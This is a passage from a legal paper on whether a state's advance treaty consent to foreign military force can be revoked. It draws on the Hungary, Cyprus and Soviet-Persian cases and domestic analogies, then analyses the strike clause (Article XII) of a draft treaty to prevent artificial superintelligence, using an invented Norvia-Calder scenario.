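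Hungary's case supports the view that a state can withdraw its consent freely. The Warsaw Treaty had a term of twenty years and did not let members leave early, so Hungary had no evident right under it to leave after eighteen months. The General Assembly nevertheless called on the Soviet Union on 4 November 1956 to withdraw all its forces without delay. Raube cites this episode in her discussion of revocation. The resolution shows that states gave the treaty's fixed term no weight, but it does not show why, because the Assembly was responding to a brutal attack under a treaty of mutual defence and did not analyse Hungary's notice of withdrawal.

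### Leaving by the rules of the Vienna Convention

Even if consent is as binding as any other treaty promise, a state can end it by lawfully leaving the treaty. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time with the consent of all the other parties. Arms control treaties usually contain a withdrawal clause. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

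Under Article 56, a party may leave a treaty that has no exit provision only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the International Law Commission's early drafts, proposed in 1963 to list the kinds of treaty that imply a right to leave. According to Raube, his list included any "treaty of alliance or of military co-operation". The final text contains no list, and an arms control treaty with an intervention clause would not fit easily into Waldock's category. States leave alliances when their political interests diverge, but the parties to an arms control treaty want it to hold when one of them is tempted to leave.

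The Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus has no exit provision either. On 1 January 1964 President Makarios announced that Cyprus was ending its treaties with the guarantors, but under British pressure he soon said only that he wanted them ended by appropriate means. If Article 56 expresses the general rule, Cyprus cannot leave unless the others agree, and its 1960 consent lasts indefinitely. This is probably the most uncomfortable consequence of treating consent to force as an ordinary treaty promise.

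Articles 60 and 62 offer earlier exits, but neither helps a state that has cheated. Under Article 60, a material breach by one party allows the others to suspend or end the treaty, but the party in breach cannot rely on its own violation to do so. In a treaty with many parties, the others must agree unanimously to end it for the violator. In the bombing case that would be unwise, because it would also end the article that lets them strike. Article 60 also allows them to suspend just part of the treaty, so they could withhold its benefits and keep that article.

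Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A change of government is not enough. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that the fall of communism partly justified abandoning a dam project with Czechoslovakia. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. The article might help a government whose treaty partner has since become its military enemy, because permission to destroy a building is much more dangerous when the neighbour that holds it is no longer friendly. Even then, the state must notify the other parties and normally wait three months.

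A state that has violated a treaty may give notice of withdrawal and wait out the notice period. After inspectors challenged its declarations, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and in January 2003 claimed that it needed only one more day to complete its withdrawal. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that its performance has already created. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state remains responsible for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it committed before withdrawing.

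It is less clear that a right to bomb survives in the same way. The acting state could argue that it acquired the right when the target state built the plant, so a later exit cannot remove it. But Article 70 is more naturally read as preserving claims arising from past conduct, such as a claim for compensation. Permission to enter a country next month concerns future conduct, and a state that has validly withdrawn is no longer bound by any promise about it. Drafters could try to solve this by stating that the clause continues to apply to former parties, and the draft AI treaty has its own rule on states that withdraw. A state would have to consent to more under such a provision than under an ordinary clause, because it would remain open to attack after losing its vote, its right to information and every other benefit of membership.

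### The Soviet clause in Persia

Iran was attacked under one treaty's intervention clause, lived with the clause for decades and finally renounced it. Soviet Russia and Persia, as Iran was then known, signed the treaty of friendship in Moscow on 26 February 1921, while Soviet troops were still in northern Persia. Its terms were otherwise generous. Russia gave up the tsars' treaties, cancelled Persia's debts and handed over Russian property such as roads and a bank. In Article 5, each state promised to keep forces hostile to the other off its territory.

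In return, Persia agreed in Article 6 that Russia could send troops into its territory if a third power tried to seize control of Persia by armed intervention, used it as a base against Russia, or threatened the Russian frontier. Russia had to ask the Persian government once to remove the danger, and could act if that government was unable to do so. It had to withdraw as soon as the danger had passed.

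The Persians were uneasy and asked for clarification before they ratified the treaty. In an exchange of notes on 12 December 1921, the Soviet envoy explained that Articles 5 and 6 applied only to preparations for a considerable armed attack on Russia or its allied republics by supporters of the fallen tsarist regime and the foreign powers behind them. This explanation made the clause narrower than the treaty's text suggests. Persia reaffirmed the treaty in a 1927 agreement with Moscow.

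The Soviet Union invoked Article 6 on 25 August 1941, two months after Germany invaded it. Its note to Iran cited the activity of German agents and three earlier warnings, so the Soviet Union had met the duty to ask. It probably had not met the other conditions. Iran was neutral, and the Germans there were mostly technicians and traders, with some agents among them. This did not resemble the attack by tsarist sympathizers that the 1921 notes described. Britain, which had no comparable clause, invaded from the south on the same morning as the Soviet Union. Iranian forces resisted for a few days, and the shah abdicated in September. The Allies' need for a supply route to Russia and their fear for the oilfields explain both invasions better than Article 6 does.

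Iran did not claim in 1941 to have revoked its consent, so the episode is a test of the clause's limits, not of withdrawal. In January 1942 a new treaty replaced Article 6 as the basis for the Soviet presence, and the Soviet Union and Britain promised Iran that they would leave within six months of the end of the war. In December 1945 Stalin told the American secretary of state that the 1921 treaty gave him a right to send troops into Iran. Soviet troops stayed past the March 1946 deadline and left that May, after Iran complained to the Security Council and the United States applied pressure.

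Iran renounced Articles 5 and 6 on 5 November 1979, during its revolution. Some histories date the formal abrogation to 22 January 1980, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan. Iran kept the rest of the treaty, although Article 44(1) of the Vienna Convention would not ordinarily allow a state to renounce only part of one. Moscow did not accept the renunciation but never used the clause again.

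In *Termination of the USSR's Treaty Right of Intervention in Iran* (1980), Michael Reisman relied on two rules that apply even if Iran had no right of revocation. Article 59 of the Vienna Convention ends a treaty when all its parties make a later, incompatible one on the same subject. Iran and the Soviet Union both joined the UN in 1945, so Reisman thought the Charter might have terminated Article 6. He considered Article 103 of the Charter even stronger, because it also overrides agreements made after 1945.

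If he was right, the clause had lost its effect more than thirty years before Iran renounced it, and the 1979 announcement only confirmed this. That makes the case weak evidence that a state can revoke a valid clause. It also offers little help to the target state in the bombing case, because Article 59 cannot apply to a treaty newer than the Charter, and Article 103 does not settle whether consent survives a refusal. Still, the Soviet Union did not try to rely on its old treaty right in 1980, even with a revolution next door and an army on the border.

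### Living wills and repossessed cars

National legal systems have long dealt with consent given in advance. Raube compares international law with German and English criminal law and gives living wills and organ-donor declarations as examples. In a living will, a person gives instructions about medical treatment in case illness later prevents them from deciding. The instructions bind doctors even if nobody can confirm them with the patient.

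The comparison with a living will supports the clause when a state has no functioning government or a captured president cannot speak, but it weighs against the clause in the bombing case, where the government knows what the aircraft are for and objects to them. A living will operates only while the patient cannot decide. In both England and Germany, a patient who still has the capacity to decide can revoke it without any formality, and no doctor may rely on it to operate on someone who is refusing.

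Psychiatry provides a closer parallel. Some people with recurring mental illness sign a Ulysses contract, which asks doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they then refuse. A supporter of intervention clauses could compare a government that breaks a treaty to the patient in crisis, and argue that the earlier, calmer decision deserves more respect. But someone must first establish that the patient can no longer judge, and Dutch law, which allows these contracts, involves independent doctors and a court. No international body can declare that a government has lost the capacity to decide for its state, and a government does not lose that capacity by changing its policy on a weapon or a technology.

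Commercial law enforces advance commitments more strictly because other people rely on them, but it often separates a right from the means of enforcing it. In most American states, a lender may take back a car without going to court if the borrower has stopped paying, provided the lender does not breach the peace. If the borrower objects in person, courts generally expect the lender to stop and get an order. The borrower is still in default and has no right to keep the car. The objection removes only the lender's permission to take it without a court order. International law has a stronger reason for the same rule, since a confrontation between armed forces can become a war.

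These comparisons cannot prove what the international rule is, because states are not patients or borrowers and a treaty has a public importance that a car loan lacks. But the comparisons do undermine the claim that free withdrawal would make advance consent meaningless, since several legal systems routinely use advance consent and still give effect to a present refusal.

### Whether a revocable clause deters anyone

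The strongest practical objection to free withdrawal is that a clause will not deter a violator that can cancel it at the last moment. Withdrawal may also make the threat itself illegal. Buchan and Tsagourias cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, under which threatening force is illegal if using it would be. Under that rule, the other parties could not lawfully threaten the strike once the target state had withdrawn its consent.

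This objection does not settle the law, because a rule may hold even if it makes a clause less useful, and the parties could not gain by treaty a power that international law denies them. It has more weight in interpreting the treaty, since a tribunal would hesitate to adopt a reading that left an article with no purpose. But the article would still have some purpose if consent could be withdrawn. It could apply when no government was able to refuse, and it would show every party how seriously the others regard a breach.

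Withdrawing consent in a quiet year, with no inspection pending, also gives the other parties reason to suspect the government that does it. They can then step up surveillance, cut off supplies or prepare a case for the Security Council while the plant is still under construction. If the government waits until inspectors have found the plant, it avoids giving early warning, but the other parties already have the evidence when it objects. Both choices have drawbacks, though neither is as bad for the government as losing the plant.

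Deterrence also depends on whether a government expects an attack, which is only partly a legal question. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, although Iran had signed no intervention clause with either of them. A lawful basis might bring in more allies and make a strike less politically damaging, but a state that doubts its neighbours' willingness to fight will not change its mind because a treaty makes its consent irrevocable. Irrevocable consent would probably also reduce membership, since a government that cannot foresee who its enemies will be in twenty years has good reason to refuse it.

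### Breach without a right to strike

Hafner's fallback position falls between binding consent and free withdrawal. It holds that a state's objection makes the strike unlawful even if the objection breaches the treaty. The state is then liable for the breach, but it may not lawfully be attacked. This position fits the *Wimbledon* judgment, in which Germany had to pay damages for refusing passage, and it explains how a treaty can bind a state without permitting an attack on it. It also explains the Congo judgment without assuming that the Court said anything about treaties.

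Liability for withdrawing consent fits the Rhodes resolution less well. Article 5 describes the state as "free" to withdraw, and someone who is free to do something normally owes nothing for doing it. That rule makes sense for a government that no longer wants help against rioters. It is much less attractive when twelve states have restrained their own programmes in reliance on one another's promises, so an arms control treaty may justify liability where military assistance does not.

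It is hard to say what the liability would consist of. Renouncing the clause outright would be an unjustified repudiation, which Article 60 treats as a material breach, so the other parties could suspend the treaty's benefits. They could also take countermeasures short of force. Compensation is harder to calculate, because the loss from not being able to bomb a plant is mainly an increase in danger, and no tribunal has a settled way to value that. The government was also already in breach when it built the plant, so refusing to let others destroy it adds a second wrong but perhaps no additional loss. Unless the treaty attaches specific consequences to the refusal itself, such as automatic sanctions or the forfeiture of a deposit, the liability may be mostly nominal.

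This position also rewards surprise. If consent lasts until the state withdraws it, an acting state that gives warning invites the objection that would make its strike illegal, while one that attacks without warning meets no objection until after it has struck. Surprise attacks are a dangerous way to enforce a treaty. Article 6 of the 1921 treaty avoided part of the problem by requiring Russia to call on Persia to act before sending in troops. A target state can protect itself by sending the other parties a standing refusal well in advance, but a government planning to violate the treaty would have good reason to do the same.

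## The military clause in a draft superintelligence treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty lists military strikes among the steps one party may take against another, so it avoids the kind of dispute Greece and Turkey had over the word "action". The institute is a private research group, and its draft has no legal force because no state has adopted it. The draft is still a useful test because a single article covers parties, former parties and states that never joined, and these have consented to very different things.

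The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) followed in November with a revised text and commentary. The paper appeared again in conference proceedings in July 2026, but there Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) refer readers to the earlier version of the paper for the treaty itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues offer the text as an illustration that states would negotiate and experts would revise.

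### What the draft forbids

Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The draft defines ASI as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows at what point AI training becomes that dangerous, so the draft also bans steps well short of it. It forbids training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train or violations harder to detect.

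An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. A technical body under the Council coordinates monitoring and can propose changes to the limits.

### How Article XII works

Article XII lets a party take *Protective Actions*, the draft's name for sabotage, seizure and military strikes against prohibited AI projects. The party must have "credible evidence" that a state or other actor "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at artificial superintelligence in violation of the draft. The action must be necessary and proportionate.

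Article II presumes that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. The draft provides no way to rebut this, so the evidence does not have to concern superintelligence itself. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a government secretly repeated that run, other parties could treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence, although the original caused no disaster. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because better algorithms yield more capable models from the same amount of computation. That is a good reason to inspect a run but a weaker reason to bomb one, because whether force is necessary and proportionate depends on how dangerous that particular run is.

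Each party judges the evidence for itself. The Executive Council can find a violation and recommend Protective Actions under Article XI, but a party does not have to wait for the Council. The clause resembles the Cyprus guarantee here, but it exposes every party to the same risk. Article XII does not exempt the United States or China, so a small party could invoke it against an American data centre.

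Force is meant to be a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the draft waives this order in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and most serious violations would be time-sensitive. Running continuously at their rated speed, sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 2,000 would need about six days. Article XI gives an accused party five days to explain itself, and a challenge inspection allows it another 24 hours to open the site, so even a fast dispute procedure could take as long as the violation.

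The permitted measures are cyber operations, seizing chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and disabling particular facilities. The draft rules out annexation, permanent occupation, regime change, and taking resources. When it begins, or as soon as security permits, the acting state must publish its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, when the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has abated.

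The Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand more monitoring or call for sanctions against the acting state. The September wording, Article XII in *If Anyone Builds It*, also required the Council to report to a conference of all the parties, but the November text drops this step. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block any finding against itself.

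### Why the institute wrote it down

Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do, but they favor an explicit clause for two reasons. They regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone understands the consequences of cheating. They also note that a written clause, unlike an unwritten threat, can contain limits such as the public statement and the ban on regime change.

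The second reason has merit. The June 2025 strikes on Iran showed that governments can attack without any treaty clause, and a government that feared extinction would probably attack a data centre without one. A clause that requires such a government to publish its aims and stop when it has achieved them might reduce the harm. It could do so even if it gave no valid permission to attack, because a state can accept limits on force without receiving a right to use it.

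The precedents offered for Article XII give less support to its legality. They include UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 strikes, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes. None involves a treaty in which the target had agreed to be attacked, except Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives the decision to the Security Council. The list omits the treaties that purportedly recorded such agreement, including those for Cyprus and West Africa.

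### Self-defence or consent

Article XII begins by invoking the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter and adds that "self-defense may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI". The next paragraph says the article "authorizes" Protective Actions. These are different legal grounds. A state that acts in self-defence uses a right it already has, while an authorization gives it a right it would otherwise lack. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide published in May 2026, has the same ambiguity. In one place it says the agreement "acknowledges the right" of states to conduct cyber and military operations, and in another it says Article XII "authorizes" them to act.

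Self-defence is a weak basis for most of what the article permits. *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law*, an overview by the law firm ARROWS, makes the usual distinction between pre-emptive force against an imminent threat, which has some acceptance, and preventive force against a possible future one, which has no valid basis in the Charter. The Center for International Policy likewise describes the doctrines of preventive self-defence that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 as legally contested. The draft uses the word "pre-emptive", but "imminently" in its trigger refers to the start of forbidden AI work, not to an attack, and an unauthorized training run might be years away from any danger.

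Defenders of the draft can invoke the last-chance reading of imminence if a project is about to create a system that nobody could stop afterwards. But that reading still requires an expected attack, and the government running the project may not intend one. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers will lose control of what they build.

The parties also "recognize" in Article XII that ASI development anywhere would threaten them all. A party would then find it hard to claim that its own project endangered nobody. But a threat is not an armed attack, and a group of states cannot widen Article 51 for other UN members by agreeing among themselves on what it means.

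Consent would be a better basis, and several phrases in the article could be read as giving it. The article "authorizes" action against "a State or other actor (whether a Party or a non-Party)", which includes the states that sign. The permitted measures include "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware", and the parties agree that actions meeting the article's conditions are "not construed as an act of aggression". A state that used force could reasonably argue that a government that ratified these words accepted the possibility of a strike on its own territory.

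The draft contains no statement that each party consents to Protective Actions on its territory, whereas Cuba's 1903 treaty with the United States used the word "consents". The claim of consent is also weaker because the same sentence authorizes force against both parties and non-parties. Non-parties have not agreed to the treaty, so the authority to strike them must come from elsewhere, and a lawyer for the target state could argue that the authority to strike parties comes from the same source. On that reading, the parties have acknowledged a right of self-defence without creating any new permission.

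The scope of any consent can also change after ratification. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately for thirty days, and the Council can then keep the change in place. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the Council agrees, so the United States and China could rewrite Article XII without another party's vote. At the outset, major revisions need only the agreement of these two governments, though Scher and colleagues describe the bar as high. A treaty may provide for amendment in this way, but a state that ratified one list of forbidden activities might face a strike over a different one. That is far from the consent to "a given act" in the International Law Commission's rule.

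### One hidden data centre

Suppose the agreement enters into force on 1 January 2029 and Norvia, an invented state, joins that day. On 1 April 2032, Norvia begins a secret training run on 2,000 H100-equivalent chips in a converted warehouse. At half their rated speed, the chips pass the 10²² FLOP limit for unmonitored runs in under three hours and will pass 10²⁴ FLOP on 12 April.

Another party, Calder, hears of the warehouse from an engineer on 3 April and raises the matter under Article XI the next day. Norvia replies on 9 April that the building processes weather data. The Council orders a challenge inspection on 10 April, and Norvia turns the inspectors away on 11 April. Calder prepares to bomb the warehouse on the morning of 12 April.

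In one version, a group of officers has been running the project without the government's knowledge and controls the site. Norvia's president telephones Calder that night and asks it to destroy the site. Her present consent gives the strike a legal basis, provided that Calder hits only what she has agreed to. Article XII adds only some conditions and a duty to publish a statement. The clause would matter more if the officers had arrested the president before she could call. The draft would then be the last expression of Norvia's will, though a tribunal would still have to decide whether its words amount to consent.

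In another version, the president calls to refuse, and Norvia tells every party and the Security Council that it does not agree to any attack. Calder answers that Norvia is still bound by the agreement, that it must give twelve months' notice to leave, and that an objection is not a notice of withdrawal. Calder may be right, and Norvia has clearly broken the agreement. But most scholars think that a government's refusal makes the strike unlawful even if the refusal is itself a breach. Article XII is unlikely to persuade them otherwise, because it contains no express consent and lets Calder judge its own evidence. If the Council had recommended the strike, Calder could at least point to a collective decision, as an African organization could, but it would still be attacking a government that had refused.

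Calder and the other parties could lawfully stop trading with Norvia, freeze its assets and take the case to the Security Council. Calder's government might object that these steps will not stop the run by morning. That is the best practical argument for the clause. But urgency does not by itself make force lawful, and on 12 April the warehouse will have passed a numerical limit that other developers passed years earlier.

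The law of armed conflict would also govern a strike. When Iran attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Just Security concluded that this law applied whether or not Iran had a right to use force. The law protects civilian objects unless they contribute effectively to military action and their destruction offers a definite military advantage. A company's data centre training a forbidden model might not meet both conditions, even if the model is dangerous. The data centre may also store hospital records or process payments. Article XII requires parties to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but that wording cannot lower the standard that already binds them.

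### After twelve months' notice

In the last version, Norvia gives notice on 1 February 2031 and leaves on 1 February 2032, two months before the run begins. Article XV requires a departing state to help the others certify, during its notice period, that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, which includes giving up or destroying its large chip clusters. Norvia hides 2,000 chips. Under Article XV(4), a state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence indicates that it is pursuing ASI.

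Calder can say that Norvia accepted this rule when it joined and knew that it would outlast membership. International law allows treaties to impose duties that survive withdrawal, so Calder has a stronger argument here than it would against a state that never signed. The draft's wording weakens that argument, however, because Article XV(4) describes the departed state as "therefore a non-Party", and Article XII already claims to cover non-parties. Read this way, Article XV(4) only confirms that leaving the agreement provides no protection, and Calder can rely only on self-defence.

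A clearer text would leave Norvia open to attack indefinitely. But if its consent can lapse when it objects as a member, it is hard to see why that consent should become irrevocable once it has left. Norvia is still responsible for the chips it failed to surrender before leaving, so the other states can demand them and impose peaceful countermeasures until it complies.

Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The Security Council imposed those sanctions under authority that came from North Korea's UN membership, not from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they involved no military strike. The example supports referring a former party to the Council, which the draft already lists as an earlier step.

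The length of the notice period matters because any consent is most secure while the state is still a member. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months instead of twelve, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and members should be able to respond before an outsider overtakes them. A shorter notice period would make the agreement easier to join, but would give the other members less time to inspect a departing state and remove its chips. Finke leaves open how members should treat a withdrawal they consider improper, which is when a clause like Article XV(4) would matter.

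He also suggests that the rise of such a competitor might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from a treaty. That argument would be difficult to make under this draft, because the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and Articles I and XII show that they foresaw ASI projects in states outside the agreement.

### States that never joined

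Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the draft cannot bind non-parties, but its Article I denies them AI chips and related manufacturing equipment "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". It also obliges parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against ASI development in those states.

Much of this is lawful without the non-party's agreement. States may generally refuse to sell chips to a country, and may persuade others to refuse, unless a trade agreement prevents it. But a non-party keeps the full protection of Article 2(4) against bombing, destructive sabotage and the seizure of property on its territory. Under the General Assembly's definition of aggression, a state commits aggression if it lets another use its territory to commit aggression against a third state, so a party that lent Calder an airfield for such an attack might share responsibility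 for it.

Scher and colleagues have a practical reason for wanting treaty members to have power over non-members. They estimate that an American pause would hold for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would fail within a couple of years unless the two states could restrain everyone else. If one ASI anywhere endangers every state, a treaty that binds only its members does not solve the problem. But the law does not let a group of states acquire power over others by agreeing to it among themselves.

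The reference to non-parties also endangers the rest of the draft. If Article XII licenses unlawful attacks on third states, the limits on training, the chip inspections and the protection for whistleblowers are void along with it under Article 44(5). To avoid this, a tribunal could rely on the opening paragraph on self-defence and read Article XII as permitting force against non-parties only where Article 51 already does. But the same sentence authorizes force against parties, so this reading would also make it hard to find that the parties consented to force against themselves.

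The Security Council is a more promising route against a non-party. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so if both wanted to stop an ASI project under the agreement, two of the most likely objections would be gone. They would still need nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is a special difficulty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it does with nuclear safeguards, without becoming a party. They do not discuss how Article XII would apply to it. China claims the island as its territory, so it would have an additional motive to find credible evidence there. The draft bans using Protective Actions as a pretext for acquiring territory, but the Council that reviews abuses could not act against China without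 China's agreement.

### A promise not to fight back

In Article XII(8), the parties agree not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocative and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that actions meeting the article's requirements do not justify the use of force. These three promises differ in how much they require of the target state.

A state can easily give up sanctions, since it agrees to limits on restricting trade whenever it signs a trade agreement. By promising not to carry out armed reprisals, it gives up no legal right, because international law already forbids using force merely to punish another state. The promise that a strike will not justify force goes further, because it seems to rule out even intercepting the attacking aircraft.

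The target state also gives up nothing by making this last promise if its consent is still valid. Force that a state has accepted is not an armed attack on it, so no right of self-defence arises, just as a householder cannot claim self-defence against a builder hired to knock down a wall. The promise matters only if the consent has lapsed or never existed. The strike is then an armed attack, and the promise waives the state's right of self-defence.

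Supporters of a waiver have a respectable textual case. Article 51 provides that "nothing in the present Charter" shall impair the right of self-defence, and does not mention other treaties. Self-defence is also a right, not a duty, so a state may decline to use it. Some states have accepted severe limits on their means of defence, as Italy did in its 1947 peace treaty, which restricted the size and weapons of its armed forces.

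The objections are stronger. Limits on a state's forces leave it free to resist with what it has, but this clause would require it to stand by during an unlawful attack. Article 51 calls the right of self-defence "inherent", which suggests that states do not hold it by agreement alone. The ban on aggression would mean little if a weak state could be pressed into promising not to resist. Under Article 21 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a lawful measure of self-defence is not wrongful even if it breaks another obligation. If Norvia shot down Calder's aircraft during an illegal strike, it could admit breaking Article XII(8) and still have a complete defence.

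Norvia's allies are a further difficulty, because self-defence may be collective and Norvia could ask another state for help. An ally outside the agreement would not be bound by it, while an ally that is a party would have to choose between complying with Article XII(8) and honouring its defence pact.

The promise also depends on judgements that the target state would make under attack, because it covers only "measured" actions that meet the article's requirements. If Norvia's commanders saw bombers approaching, they could not know whether Calder meant to destroy one warehouse or the air force. Calder's statement might reassure them, but the draft allows Calder to delay publishing it for security reasons. In a strike between nuclear-armed states, that uncertainty would matter far more than the waiver's legal status.

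### Whether the treaty needs the clause

International lawyers do not seem to have published a detailed critique of Article XII. Most of the public argument comes from people who work on AI policy, and it began before the draft existed. In a 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in countries that had not agreed to a moratorium. One participant in an online discussion of the article called the idea "an unprecedented sanctioning of force". The participant accepted that Israel had been right to carry out one past attack, but noted that states had never signed an agreement to bomb anyone suspected of building a reactor, despite widespread fear of nuclear proliferation.

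The objection that the clause is unprecedented holds only for arms control, since states have signed intervention clauses in other kinds of treaties. The more useful part of the objection is that nonproliferation had some success without such a clause. Governments that wanted to strike did so at their own legal risk, and the rest of the system did not depend on whether they were right.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes an agreement along those lines, with the same 10²⁴ limit on training. Its parties would report suspected violations to the Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Its articles on monitoring and disputes do not mention military force. These terms are much easier to defend in law, but they leave open what happens if a permanent member cheats.

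Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that military enforcement may be unnecessary. They start by assuming, as people who favour a race to ASI do, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, a race would be disastrous because it would invite attack by rivals, raise the chance of losing control of the system and concentrate power at home. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds ASI, and would build it only if it expected others to. They conclude that once leaders understand this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

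The model is a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too. In the example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. Even quite poor verification could then be enough, and threats of force would add little.

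The result depends heavily on the value a government places on winning alone. If that value is 12 rather than 2, racing is its best choice whatever the other government does, and trust no longer helps. Scher and colleagues worry about such governments, which would see a superintelligence as beneficial when it was destructive. A military threat is one way to change their calculation. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the threat of war already exists without a treaty. Their argument relies on that threat, since they expect adversaries to attack an ASI project, or at least expect leaders to fear an attack.

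Both sides therefore rely on the possibility of force, but they differ over whether a treaty should authorize it. Omitting the military clause gives up any claim that the target state consented to force, though that claim is weak under the present draft. Omitting it also protects the inspections and training limits from the argument that an unlawful clause voids the rest of the treaty. Including the clause gives clearer warning and allows some control over how states carry out strikes, but it may also drive states away, as the ECOWAS clause seems to have done.

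## Other ways to write the clause

Drafters have several options between the strike clause in the draft AI treaty and a text like Miotti's, which leaves force out. They can ask for the target state's consent before each strike, refer violations to the Security Council, or have the Council approve the treaty's enforcement terms. They can also control the hardware instead of bombing it, or settle only what happens after a strike. Only the options that go through the Council can make it lawful to bomb a state whose government objects.

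### Fresh consent before each operation

Drafters can build on the Rhodes resolution, which requires a fresh request even when a treaty promises help. The target state agrees only to a procedure. If inspectors find a forbidden data centre, the other parties offer to destroy it, and the government accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the strike rests on consent given at the time and raises no difficulty under jus cogens or the Charter.

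This design fails against a government that runs the forbidden project itself, because that government will refuse consent. It helps when officers, a company or a criminal group runs the project and the government cannot stop them. Even then, the person entitled to consent may be unreachable. In Niger in 2023, lawyers had to consider whether a captive president's newspaper article counted as an invitation to intervene. A treaty could list, in order, the officials who may consent, ending with someone stationed abroad, such as the state's delegate to the treaty body. Plotters could still dismiss the delegate, and the other parties would then have to decide whether the dismissal was valid.

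Drafters can also penalize refusal. Under its standard agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, can ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site. The state must normally agree to the visit, but if the agency's Board of Governors decides that access is essential and urgent, the state must grant it without delay. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites at Yongbyon in North Korea. North Korea refused, and in April the Board reported it to the Security Council. The agency did not force its way in, and the Board did not have to prove what the sites contained. Similarly, if a government refused a strike, an AI treaty could require it to close the site under inspection within a few days or lose its supply of chips.

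### Referral to the Security Council

Most arms control treaties with serious enforcement terms send the worst cases to the Security Council. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties can suspend a violator's rights and recommend collective measures that conform to international law. They must bring particularly grave cases to the General Assembly and the Council. The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to both bodies, and lets the Board cut off assistance and demand the return of materials the agency supplied.

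The target state agrees to inspections and to the treaty body's power to find a breach. It gives no new consent to force, because it accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. Neither its objection nor its withdrawal from the treaty has any legal effect on the Council.

The results depend on the politics of the Council. The IAEA Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Board reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council adopted no resolution on the matter until 2006 and imposed broad sanctions only that October, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. An advance warning from the Council may also have little effect, as it did in Syria. In Resolution 2118 of September 2013, the Council decided to impose Chapter VII measures if Syria broke its promise to give up chemical weapons. Investigators later attributed several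 chemical attacks to Syrian forces, but Russia and China vetoed a sanctions resolution in February 2017. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. By then the United States had bombed Syria twice over chemical attacks without the Council's authority, the second time with Britain and France.

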